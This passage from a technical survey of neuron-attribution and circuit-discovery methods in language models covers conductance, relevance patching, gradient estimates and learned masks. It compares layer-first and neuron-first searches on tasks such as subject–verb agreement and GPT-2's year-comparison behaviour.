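$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each term is the part of the gradient that flows through one neuron. Keeping only the term for neuron $j$ and summing over the inputs gives the neuron's conductance:

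$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Conservation holds because summing over all the neurons in the layer gives the full gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$. The conductances therefore sum to the same total as the input scores, $F(x) - F(x')$.

The integral matters most when a neuron has saturated, meaning that small changes to it no longer affect the output. Suppose $y = 2x$ and the output is the smaller of $y$ and 1. At $x = 1$ the neuron's activation is 2 and the gradient is zero, so gradient times activation gives the neuron no credit. But between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.5$ the output rises from 0 to 1, and conductance assigns this full change of 1 to the neuron. (The paper prints "max" in this example, but its numbers require "min".)

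Gradient times activation can also give too much credit. If $y = x$ and the output is the amount by which $y$ exceeds 1, an input of 1.1 produces an output of 0.1. The gradient is 1 and the activation is 1.1, so the score is 1.1, eleven times the output, whereas conductance gives 0.1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. For each of 100 images, they ablated the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time. Conductance scores correlated with the resulting drops at 0.79, while gradient times activation reached 0.92. The researchers argue that the test favours gradient times activation because ablating one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. Ablating several filters together gave stronger evidence for conductance. Removing an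 average of 3.7 high-conductance filters changed the predicted label, and only three images needed more than ten.

Small classifiers trained on the five filters that conductance ranked highest for a set of five image labels had an average accuracy of 69%, against 57% for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the accuracies were 88% and 84%. High conductance therefore seems to identify useful filters, at least in image classifiers, but the experiments don't establish that conductance is the best method for predicting ablation effects.

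### Why equal totals cannot rank layers

In a network without skip connections, all of the input's influence passes through every layer, so by conservation the conductances of the neurons in each layer sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. Because these sums are always equal, they cannot show that one layer matters more than another. Conductance can still compare neurons within a layer, and it can show that one layer concentrates its influence in a few neurons while another spreads it widely.

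In a transformer, the residual stream carries some of the influence around each MLP block, so the conductances of a block's neurons no longer have to sum to the whole output. In the linear two-block example with a baseline input of 0, the output is 6. The neurons in block 1 have conductances of 6 and −2, which sum to 4, and the remaining 2 goes around the block. Block 2 has a total conductance of 3, and the other 3 goes around it. The two totals now differ, so they can be used to rank the blocks.

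The totals still cannot be added across layers. They equal the blocks' ablation effects, 4 and 3, and like those effects they count the path through both blocks twice. In a model with dozens of layers, a single long path may be counted dozens of times. A chart of summed neuron conductance by layer therefore shows how much influence passes through each block, not how the output divides among blocks.

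### The choice of path

Computing conductance from its definition requires the gradient of every neuron with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this so slow that they limited their ablation test to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the problem with some algebra. Along the straight path each input changes at the constant rate $x_i - x_i'$, so the chain rule turns the sum over inputs into the neuron's own rate of change:

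$$\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} = \frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}, \qquad \mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

This is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer itself, along the curve that the activations trace as the input moves in a straight line. In practice one takes $n$ small steps. At each step $x^{(k)}$, one multiplies the gradient by the change in activation since the previous step and adds up the results:

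$$\mathrm{Cond}_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial y_j}\,\bigl(y_j(x^{(k)}) - y_j(x^{(k-1)})\bigr).$$

A single backward pass per step gives the gradients for all neurons at once.

Later work on language models changed the formula in ways that affect conservation. IG-inputs, one of two variants that Arora and colleagues compare, averages the gradient over the same path but multiplies the average by the neuron's total change. This gives the wrong contribution if the activation changes faster on some parts of the path than on others. For example, if $y = x^2$ and $F = y^2$, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises $F$ by 1. Conductance gives the neuron 1, while IG-inputs gives it 2/3.

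The other variant, IG-activations, keeps the prompt fixed and moves the neuron's activation in a straight line from its value on another prompt to its actual value. If only one neuron moves, its exact score equals the effect of patching that neuron alone, by the gradient theorem. If all the neurons in a block move together, their scores sum exactly to the effect of patching the whole block. Moving them together therefore comes closest to dividing a layer's total effect, although a neuron's share may differ from the effect of patching it alone.

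The table applies these methods to the nonlinear two-block example, in which removing both neurons lowers the output by 3.

| Score | +3 neuron | −1 neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Gradient times activation | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Removing each neuron alone | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Conductance, from an input of 0 | 4 | −1.33 | 2.67 |
| Integrated gradients, both neurons scaled together from zero | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

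Only the last row sums to the block's ablation effect. Conductance conserves the full output instead, since its total of 2.67 and the 1.33 that goes around block 1 add up to 4. Neuron scores can be compared with a layer score only if both refer to the same change.

Scores that sum to the correct total for a layer can also be inaccurate for a subset of its neurons. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits by resetting the 10% of neurons furthest from their baseline activations to those baselines, then comparing the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, conductance, which conserves the total, had an average error of about 256, no better than the 255 from simply multiplying the gradient by the difference from baseline, which does not. DeepLIFT, an older method that passes differences from a baseline back through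 the network by fixed rules, had an error of 146 and ran far faster.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) avoids the integral by simplifying the model before taking gradients. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) bases the method on layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. The older method passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it.

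RelP runs the model normally on the prompt, then holds part of each nonlinear operation constant at its value from that run. A gated MLP's activation function, SiLU, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. Freezing this factor makes the function linear.

| Operation | What it does | What RelP freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides the vector by its size | The divisor |
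| SiLU | Multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input | The factor |
| Attention | Takes a weighted sum of vectors from several positions | The weights |

One backward pass through this simplified model gives a coefficient $\rho_u$ for each neuron. If there is a second prompt for comparison, the neuron's score is the difference in its activation between the prompts, multiplied by $\rho_u$. Without a second prompt, the score is $h_u\rho_u$.

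Gated MLPs also need the half rule, because even with the SiLU factor frozen, a neuron's activation is a product of two quantities that both depend on the incoming stream. If the frozen factor is 0.88 and the two quantities are 2 and 3, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Gradient times input assigns 5.28 to each quantity, so the total is twice the activation. The half rule reduces each share to 2.64. Without it, the credit for a path through ten gated MLPs would be $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times too large.

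Relevance is then conserved at every step. Take a linear step that turns activations $a_i$ into $b_j = \sum_i J_{ji}a_i$. The backward pass computes $\rho_i = \sum_j J_{ji}\rho_j$, so

$$\sum_i a_i\rho_i = \sum_j \Bigl(\sum_i J_{ji}a_i\Bigr)\rho_j = \sum_j b_j\rho_j.$$

Total relevance is the same before and after the step. Where the residual stream splits around a block, the stream vector's relevance is the relevance that returns through the block plus the relevance that returns around it. Arora and colleagues repeat this argument from the logits down to the embeddings to show that RelP conserves the total without numerical integration.

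This argument covers only the version without a second prompt. With two prompts, the frozen divisors, factors and weights come from one prompt and would differ on the other, so the scores need not sum to the real difference in output. Bias terms also absorb some relevance, although Llama's MLPs have no biases. Like conductances, RelP scores count shared paths repeatedly. For example, a neuron in layer 5 and a neuron it activates in layer 20 both receive credit for the same path.

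Freezing also removes some real effects. A neuron may matter because it changes which earlier token a head attends to, but RelP holds the attention weights constant, so the neuron gets no credit for this. Freezing the divisor likewise hides the effect of neurons that work by changing the size of the residual stream, such as the confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium.

Despite these omissions, RelP can estimate patching effects much better than ordinary gradients do. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with actual activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to pick the right one of two names. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the ordinary gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the patching results, and RelP's estimates had one of 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. The researchers summed the scores over all the entries of each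 output before comparing them, so the experiment shows that RelP estimates the effects of whole blocks well but doesn't test whether it ranks the neurons inside a block correctly.

### Subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

In their subject-verb agreement experiment, Arora and colleagues tested RelP on individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using four types of sentence. In the simplest, "The parents" should continue with "are" and "The parent" with "is". In the others, a relative clause or a phrase such as "near the cars" complicates the choice. For each type, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find neurons and another 40 to test them.

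The researchers scored every neuron by its effect on the logit difference between the two verb forms and kept the $k$ highest as a circuit. They treated the same neuron at two token positions as two units. They measured the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the logit difference that remained when they replaced the other units with their average activations. They also ablated the circuit and measured the share that remained. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

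With integrated gradients computed in ten steps, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Switching to RelP closed this gap and reduced the number of backward passes from ten to one. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, in a model with roughly 459,000 neurons at each token position. Activations also outperformed outputs in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in Llama when the scoring method did not use a second sentence for comparison.

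The result concerns the MLP neurons' part of the behaviour, because both tests use a baseline that ablates only units of the chosen type. It doesn't show that 200 neurons could produce agreement without the attention heads. The sentences also follow fixed templates.

RelP has less of an advantage on larger units. Arora and colleagues ran it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks by how far their behaviour departs from the full model's. RelP's average error in Llama 3.1 was 0.08, the same as the best simple gradient method's. Its benefit may therefore depend on the size of the units, though the benchmark also used different tasks.

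Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used RelP to follow agreement through the training of the 16-layer model Pythia-1b. They scored neurons at the subject's position, used the scores only to find candidates, and then intervened on the highest-ranked ones. They measured circuit size as the smallest number of neurons with at least half the full effect in two tests: replacing the neurons' activations with averages, and swapping in their values from the sentence with the other grammatical number.

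This number was 42 at training step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000. The model reached 99% accuracy by step 2,000 and finished training at 95%, so the number of neurons that share a behaviour can change a lot while performance stays high. The counts are approximate because Yao and colleagues interpolated between powers of two. Their threshold of half the effect is also much easier to meet than the near-perfect scores in Llama, so these counts aren't comparable with the circuit size there.

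### Why the choice of coordinates matters

Conservation holds for both MLP activations and MLP outputs, so it cannot explain why activations gave smaller circuits. Suppose an active neuron adds 1 to each of four entries in the block's output, and each entry adds 1 to the answer's logit. The total contribution is 4 either way, but covering it takes one neuron when the units are activations and four entries when they are outputs.

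If four neurons all wrote to the same output entry, however, the outputs would give the smaller description, so which coordinates are better is an empirical question. Arora and colleagues attribute the activations' advantage to the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately. Their score distributions fit this explanation. Activation scores were more spread out than output scores and had more extreme values, so a few top neurons covered more of the total.

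The choice of coordinates also affects which layers appear to matter. Most of the highest-scoring output entries were in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring activations were spread more evenly through the model. Counting top-scoring units in each layer would therefore rank the layers differently in each set of coordinates. Summing scores within each block is safer, because the simple gradient estimate gives a block the same total in either set.

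The difference in coordinates may also explain a conflicting result. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's agreement behaviour, but it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of this kind used MLP outputs as neurons. But the coordinates may not be the whole explanation, because the models also differ greatly in size and Llama's gated MLPs may favour sparser activations.

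Even with activations, the choice of baseline can add neurons to a circuit that have little to do with the task. A neuron with a constant activation of 10 can receive a large score against a baseline of zero, but its score is zero when the baseline is its activation on a second prompt, which is also 10. When Arora and colleagues traced circuits without a second prompt, they removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every dataset and at many token positions.

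### Other scoring methods in 2026

Some researchers still use the plain gradient estimate. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) sums each neuron's estimate over the examples in a task, so a neuron that helps on half of the examples and hurts on the other half can score near zero. It also scores neurons only at the last token of the prompt, which leaves out those that act at earlier positions. *CRANE* (2026) instead uses layer-wise relevance propagation to find neurons that matter for particular languages in multilingual models. It combines each neuron's scores across tokens, so its ranking accounts for earlier positions but doesn't show where in the sentence a neuron mattered.

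*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that divides credit without using gradients. UNPACK starts with each component's direct effect on the answer. It divides a block's credit among its neurons according to how far each neuron's output points along the answer direction, then passes each neuron's share back to the earlier components that activated it. For blocks further back, it uses the direction of the block's own output instead of the answer direction.

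Dividing credit proportionally becomes unstable when positive and negative outputs nearly cancel, because the divisor approaches zero. UNPACK keeps the divisor at or above 80% of the outputs' total absolute size. This prevents extreme scores but breaks exact conservation. In the two-neuron example, the outputs of +3 and −1 sum to 2, and their absolute sizes sum to 4. UNPACK divides by 3.2 instead of 2, so a credit of 2 becomes shares of 1.875 and −0.625. These sum to 1.25, so more than a third of the block's credit is lost. Since blocks often contain many neurons with opposing effects, UNPACK's neuron scores could fall well short of a block's total.

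Chen and colleagues checked their scores against interventions only for whole components. In models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, their measure of how strongly a component influences later ones had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with the damage from cutting that influence. They also found that when control prompts left out the task, components from a known GPT-2 circuit appeared much less often among the main contributors, while layer-0 components appeared almost as often as when the task was present. A matched control prompt can therefore help separate task-specific contributions from those the model makes on nearly every input.

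*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) abandons conservation and instead learns a ranking of units, which can be MLP neurons, attention heads or autoencoder features. At each training step, the method picks a random circuit size $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-ranked units active, and moves the others towards their values on a different prompt. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's original answer. Because $k$ changes throughout training, the same ranking works for circuits of every size.

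The case for this approach rests partly on a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. As *Matryoshka Attribution* summarises it, any attribution method that is both conserving and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input. The theorem does not mean that such methods always fail. In RelP's results on agreement, for example, a conserving method found neurons with large causal effects.

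The learned ranking came first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's public leaderboard, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. These scores average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, and faithfulness has no upper limit. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the circuits often exaggerated the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers acknowledge this problem and add a second measure, on which their method also did well. It counts how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits.

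Learning the ranking takes thousands of training steps, while RelP takes one backward pass per prompt. The learned scores also don't measure how much each neuron contributes, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can show which 200 neurons to keep, but measuring how much of a layer's effect they account for requires a separate ablation.

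## Searching layers first, neurons first, or both at once

To find important neurons, researchers can score the layers first and examine neurons only in the highest-scoring ones, or they can rank every neuron in the model and count how many of the top ones fall in each layer. A more recent method learns which blocks, heads and neurons to keep in a single optimisation. The choice affects the result as well as the amount of computation, because each method discards units by a different rule.

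Several groups have studied the same behaviour in GPT-2 small, which makes the searches easier to compare. Given "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17", the model should continue with a two-digit number above 43. GPT-2 splits such years into two tokens, "17" and "43", so a single next-token prediction contains the whole answer. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, generated 10,000 prompts of this form with different nouns and years. If $s$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit number $y$, their main measure is

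$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y>s} p_y - \sum_{y\le s} p_y.$$

It ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817.

### Layers first

Hanna and colleagues began with the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, which they numbered by layer from 0 to 11. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a component sends along one chosen route only. They took the replacement values from the same prompt, with the start year changed to end in "01". A block that normally raises the scores of years after 43 will then raise the scores of years after 01, including 02 to 43, which are wrong.

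They first patched each component's direct route to the logits at the last token, using 490 prompts. MLPs 8 to 11 and one attention head in layer 9 had the largest effects. MLP blocks can't read from earlier tokens, so another part of the model had to supply the start year. They then patched the routes into these four blocks, from the last one backwards, and found six more heads in layers 5 to 8. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence.

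To test the resulting circuit, the researchers ran the normal prompt through its routes and the "01" prompt through everything else. The probability difference was 0.727, about 89% of the full model's. When they swapped the two inputs, it fell to −0.366.

They also separated each block's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later MLP blocks. The table shows how much performance dropped when they patched each route.

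| Block | Direct route | Through later MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 has no later block to act through, so all of its effect is direct. Screening only by direct effect, with a strict cutoff, could have dropped MLP 8, even though MLP 8 has the largest indirect effect of the three.

Finally, Hanna and colleagues patched the direct contribution of each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10. Most had almost no effect. None of the important neurons computes "greater than" alone, and none could, because each neuron's output vector is fixed. Its activation can only strengthen or weaken one pattern of favoured years, but the correct cutoff must change with the start year. For example, the fourth most important neuron always favours later years, while the tenth lowers the scores of all years when the start year is near the end of the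 century.

Added together, the ten most important neurons produce an imperfect version of the correct pattern. The top 100 and top 200 produce a clearer one, with a consistent rise between the start year and the year after it. The evidence is a set of heat maps, which show that a few per cent of the block's neurons reproduce the shape of its output, but not what share of the probability difference those neurons account for.

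This search takes relatively few runs with exact patching. Screening 156 components and then 3,072 neurons takes 3,228 patched runs per prompt, plus the intermediate rounds that trace the heads. Patching every MLP neuron in the model would take 36,864 runs per prompt, even at the last token alone.

### When a layer screen misses important neurons

The saving depends on how well a layer's score reflects the effects of its neurons. Suppose only two neurons in MLP 5 affect the choice of year. One adds 3 to the logit difference between a right year and a wrong one, and the other subtracts 3. In MLP 6, a single neuron adds 1.

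| Block | Neuron contributions | Layer score | Sum of absolute contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 5 | +3, −3 | 0 | 6 |
| MLP 6 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

A layers-first search examines the neurons in MLP 6 but not those in MLP 5, so it misses the two strongest neurons in the model. MLP 5's score of zero correctly measures the block's net contribution on that prompt, but it is misleading about the individual neurons, because ablating the +3 neuron alone would lower the logit difference by 3. The two neurons also may not cancel on other prompts.

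The exact layer score is zero, so measuring it more accurately won't help. A better check is to add up the absolute values of the neuron contributions before deciding which blocks to examine. For direct effects, this needs no extra runs because the activations and output vectors are already available. A large sum is a reason to examine a block, but it doesn't prove that any one neuron in it matters, since thousands of tiny contributions can also produce a large sum.

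Averaging over prompts can also hide a block that helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Taking the absolute value on each prompt before averaging fixes this, but it doesn't help when neurons within a block cancel each other out on the same prompt.

### Neurons first

A neurons-first search scores every neuron, whatever its layer. Exact patching usually takes too much compute at this scale. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They instead used a gradient estimate of patching, which scores all the combinations with two forward passes and one backward pass. They then patched the combinations one by one, starting with the largest absolute estimate, to remove those whose estimates were too high.

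This verification step cannot recover neurons whose estimates are far too low, because the search never reaches them. Kramár and colleagues found that some of these misses occur because a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the output directly and removes 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

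Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute estimates, leaving the pass that blocks the neuron's own layer out of the count. In a 12-layer model, blocking the later layer in the example gives 10, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and the other ten passes give 0.1 each. The total is 11, which divided by 11 gives 1. This matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the neuron does move far up the ranking.

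Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on three of the most serious misses that GradDrop corrected. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so that miss must have had another cause. They also patched random groups of the remaining units to put a statistical bound on the size of any effect the search had still missed.

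Researchers then go from neurons back to layers, often by counting how many top-ranked neurons each layer contains. This count ignores how large the effects are and leaves out neurons below the cutoff. The table shows three hypothetical layers and a list of the top six neurons.

| Layer | Neurons and their effects | Total effect | Neurons in the top six |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 neurons, 1 each | 5 | 5 |
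| B | 1 neuron, 10 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 3,000 neurons, 0.01 each | 30 | 0 |

The count ranks the layers in the opposite order from the totals. Summing the scores of all neurons in each layer, including those below the cutoff, would avoid this if the effects are additive.

### An early neurons-first study

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, used this order to find where four language models represent grammar and word meaning. They used "neuron" in the broader sense, to mean one entry of a layer's output. BERT base has 9,984 of these, including the embedding layer.

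Earlier probing studies trained a separate classifier on each layer and compared the accuracies, which were often too close to separate the layers. Durrani and colleagues joined the outputs of all layers into one long vector and trained a single classifier on it, so that neurons from different layers competed for weight. For words $w_i$ with labels $t_i$, the classifier's weights $\theta$ minimise

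$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(t_i \mid w_i) + \lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2.$$

The $\lambda_1$ term pushes most weights to zero, which tends to leave a short list of neurons. The $\lambda_2$ term spreads weight over groups of neurons that carry similar information. The researchers ranked neurons by the absolute size of their weights, then added neurons until a classifier retrained on the selection came within about half a percentage point of the full one.

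In BERT, 400 neurons were enough to label parts of speech with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% using all 9,984. CCG supertagging, a more complex grammatical labelling task, needed 1,500 neurons. When the researchers counted the selected neurons by layer, they found those for word-level tasks mostly in the lower layers and those for syntax mostly in the higher ones. BERT was an exception, with top neurons in every layer.

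These counts are more reliable for some tasks than for others. In BERT, keeping only the top-ranked 20% of neurons gave 90.2% accuracy on parts of speech, while keeping a random 20% gave 28.5%. For supertagging, the figures were 75.1% and 71.1%. The ranking did little better than random selection there, so a layer count based on it is weak evidence.

As with any probe, a high weight in the joint classifier doesn't prove that the model uses the neuron. The residual stream can carry the same information through several layers, so a small difference in how easily the classifier can extract it could decide which layer gets the weight. On the year task, such a classifier could find neurons that encode "43" in many layers without showing which of them change the prediction.

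### Learning masks at several scales

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan, et al., 2025) searches for layers and neurons together. It assigns a trainable mask between 0 and 1 to every attention block, MLP block, attention head, MLP neuron, and entry of the attention and MLP outputs. GPT-2 small has 55,464 such units, and the method adds 55,465 trainable parameters, which implies that each unit has one mask for all token positions. The result therefore can't show at which token position a neuron matters.

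The method runs the model on a normal prompt $x$ and on a corrupted prompt $x'$, whose start year ends in "01". A unit with mask $m_u$ passes on a mixture of its two activations:

$$\tilde h_u = m_u\, h_u + (1-m_u)\, h_u(x').$$

If a neuron's activation is 5 on the normal prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, a mask of 0.75 sets it to 4. The value $h_u$ comes from the masked run, so later units respond to the changes made by earlier masks. Haider and colleagues used corrupted values instead of zeros or averages because unusual activations might lead the optimisation to a new way of solving the task rather than the model's own.

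Training minimises

$$\mathcal L = (1-\lambda)\bigl(\mathcal L_{\text{faith}} + \mathcal L_{\text{task}}\bigr) + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{sparse}}.$$

The first term is the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the masked model's. The second is positive until the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by a fixed margin. The third penalises open masks, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between circuit size and accuracy.

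During training, the method samples each mask from a distribution stretched slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, then clips it to that range, so many masks are exactly 0 or exactly 1. The penalty for a unit is the probability that its mask is above zero, which has a simple, differentiable formula. At the end, the method keeps a unit if this probability is more than one half.

In a plain sum of these penalties, the 36,864 MLP neurons would far outweigh the 12 MLP blocks. Haider and colleagues therefore rescale each scale's penalty to between 0 and 1 before combining them. If each scale's penalty is an average over its units, closing one MLP block reduces the total penalty as much as closing 3,072 neurons.

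After training, a final rule makes the scales consistent by removing every neuron inside a block whose mask is closed, even if the neuron's own mask is open.

The table gives the results for the year task. The two comparison methods remove connections between whole heads and MLP blocks. Edge pruning learns which connections to keep, and edge attribution patching ranks them by gradient.

| | Masks at several scales | Edge pruning | Edge attribution patching |
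|---|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks removed | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| MLP neurons removed | 90.9% | 0% | 0% |
| MLP output entries removed | 83.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Attention heads removed | 93.8% | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.086 |
| Accuracy | 99.2% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The zeros partly result from how the comparison works. Haider and colleagues counted a block as removed by an edge method only if it had no connections left, and edge methods cannot remove single neurons. Edge pruning did remove 98.8% of the connections, while the mask method removed 99.2%, even on the cautious assumption that all surviving units remain connected. But on the task of picking the right one of two names, the mask method removed fewer connections than either edge method.

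The accuracy measure is also lenient. It counts a prompt as correct if years more than ten after the start year receive more total probability than years more than ten before it. A circuit could pass this test without a sharp cutoff at 43.

The surviving blocks agree well with the layers-first search. The masks kept MLPs 0, 1, 8, 9, 10 and 11, which include all four late blocks that Hanna and colleagues found. They also kept six heads in layers 6 to 9 and three in layer 0. The first version of Hanna and colleagues' circuit began at the heads that carry the start year and did not include MLP 0. When they traced those heads' inputs, they too found early MLP blocks, working at the position of the start year. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives further evidence for the role of MLP 0. It uses transcoders, which are learned sparse replacements for MLP blocks, to connect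 number-related features in MLP 0 to features in MLP 10 through the same layer-9 head.

The neuron counts match less closely. The masks kept 3,366 MLP neurons, 619 of them in MLP 10, while the earlier heat maps showed a recognisable pattern with only 100. The heat maps show the shape of a single block's direct output, whereas the masks are tested on whether the whole circuit reproduces the model's probabilities. The masks kept the most neurons in MLP 0 (895) and more in MLP 1 than in MLP 9, but these counts can't be used to rank the blocks by effect because a mask records only whether a neuron stays.

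Searching at several scales together doesn't remove the error of the layer screen. For the block with contributions of +3 and −3, closing the block mask leaves the output unchanged and lowers the penalty, so the optimisation favours closing it. The parent rule then deletes both neurons. A block with only a few useful neurons could also be removed if their benefit is smaller than the reduction in penalty from closing the whole block.

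When two units carry the same information, the optimisation may also keep one and drop the other. Haider and colleagues repeated the search from five random starting points on the name task in Llama 3.2 1B and found that the surviving heads and the share of each layer removed were very similar. This doesn't show whether the same individual neurons survived each time.

In their comparison, the method took about 6 minutes and used 6.3 GB of memory, against 46 minutes and 33.4 GB for edge pruning. Edge attribution patching took 21 seconds but needed 72.8 GB because it loaded the whole dataset at once.

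### How current tools define their units

Software now makes it easy to switch between scales, but the meaning of "neuron" can change with a setting. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a library called CircuitKIT. It gives each attention head or MLP block one score at the node level, and computes separate scores for smaller units at the neuron level.

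By default, a CircuitKIT "MLP neuron" is one entry of the vector that the MLP block reads from or adds to the residual stream. Users must select the `post_act` option to score MLP neurons in the usual sense. The difference matters because Arora and colleagues needed far larger circuits with MLP outputs than with neurons in the usual sense.

Seth and colleagues tested both levels on the name task in Llama 3.2 1B, using the `post_act` option and keeping 70% of the units each time. They replaced the removed units' activations with either values from a corrupted prompt or zeros. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does on the corrupted prompt.

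| Level and scoring method | Units kept | Score with corrupted values | Score with zeros | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node, integrated gradients | 371 of 528 | 1.000 | 0.346 | 140 s |
| Neuron, integrated gradients | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 147 s |
| Node, single gradient | 371 of 528 | 0.958 | 0.215 | 82 s |
| Neuron, single gradient | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 0.893 | −0.350 | 77 s |

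With gradients, searching a million units takes about as long as searching 528. The less accurate single-gradient scores do more harm at the finer scale, where the circuit fell below the corrupted baseline when the other units were set to zero. Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 MLP neurons, so nearly nine in ten of the "neurons" in this experiment are output channels of attention heads. Keeping 70% of all units is therefore only weak evidence of how many MLP neurons the task needs.

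Replacement values also affect scores on the year task. In GPT-2 small, a CircuitKIT circuit that kept 70% of the heads and MLP blocks scored 0.973 with corrupted values and 0.700 with zeros. Results from searches that use different replacement values are therefore hard to compare.

The *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) searches layers first on a single prompt. It displays the important attention connections and MLP blocks as a graph, and clicking on a block lists the neurons that contributed most at that step. In the paper's example from OPT-125m, another small language model, the MLP block at layer 10 promotes numbers above 32 after a prompt about a war that began in 1732. The tool hides blocks below an importance threshold, but these may still contain something of interest, and lowering the threshold makes them visible.

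### Choosing a search order

Searching layers first makes the most sense when every score requires its own patched run. Screening 156 components and then 3,072 neurons takes much less computing than patching every neuron. The screen should include effects through later layers, or it may score blocks such as MLP 8 too low. It should also cover earlier token positions, where MLP 0 has its effect. Before ruling out a low-scoring block, it is worth summing the absolute values of its neurons' contributions.

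With gradient scores, searching layers first barely reduces computation, because one backward pass scores every neuron and every block. Searching neurons first is the better default if the researcher patches the top neurons to confirm their effects and reports the summed scores for each layer instead of the number of top neurons. In GPT-2 small, patching all 12 MLP blocks takes only 12 more runs per prompt and shows where the summed estimates are wrong.

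Neurons may be a better unit of analysis in some layers than in others. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many of their active features in late layers closely matched single MLP neurons. Models that used a pruned set of neurons also behaved more like the original model than those that used transcoders, although transcoders reconstructed the MLP output and isolated fine-grained concepts better. This supports splitting late blocks into neurons, as in the year task, more than splitting early ones.

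Learned masks are suited to finding a small set of units that can together produce the behaviour. They are poorly suited to dividing credit between layers, because they don't measure how much each layer contributes and may drop units that duplicate others. An argument from masks that a block is irrelevant needs a second search without block masks, to check whether any of the block's neurons survive. Masks also don't show how information passes between the surviving units, so tracing those connections takes a further search.

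## Testing whether the neurons' effects add up to the layer's

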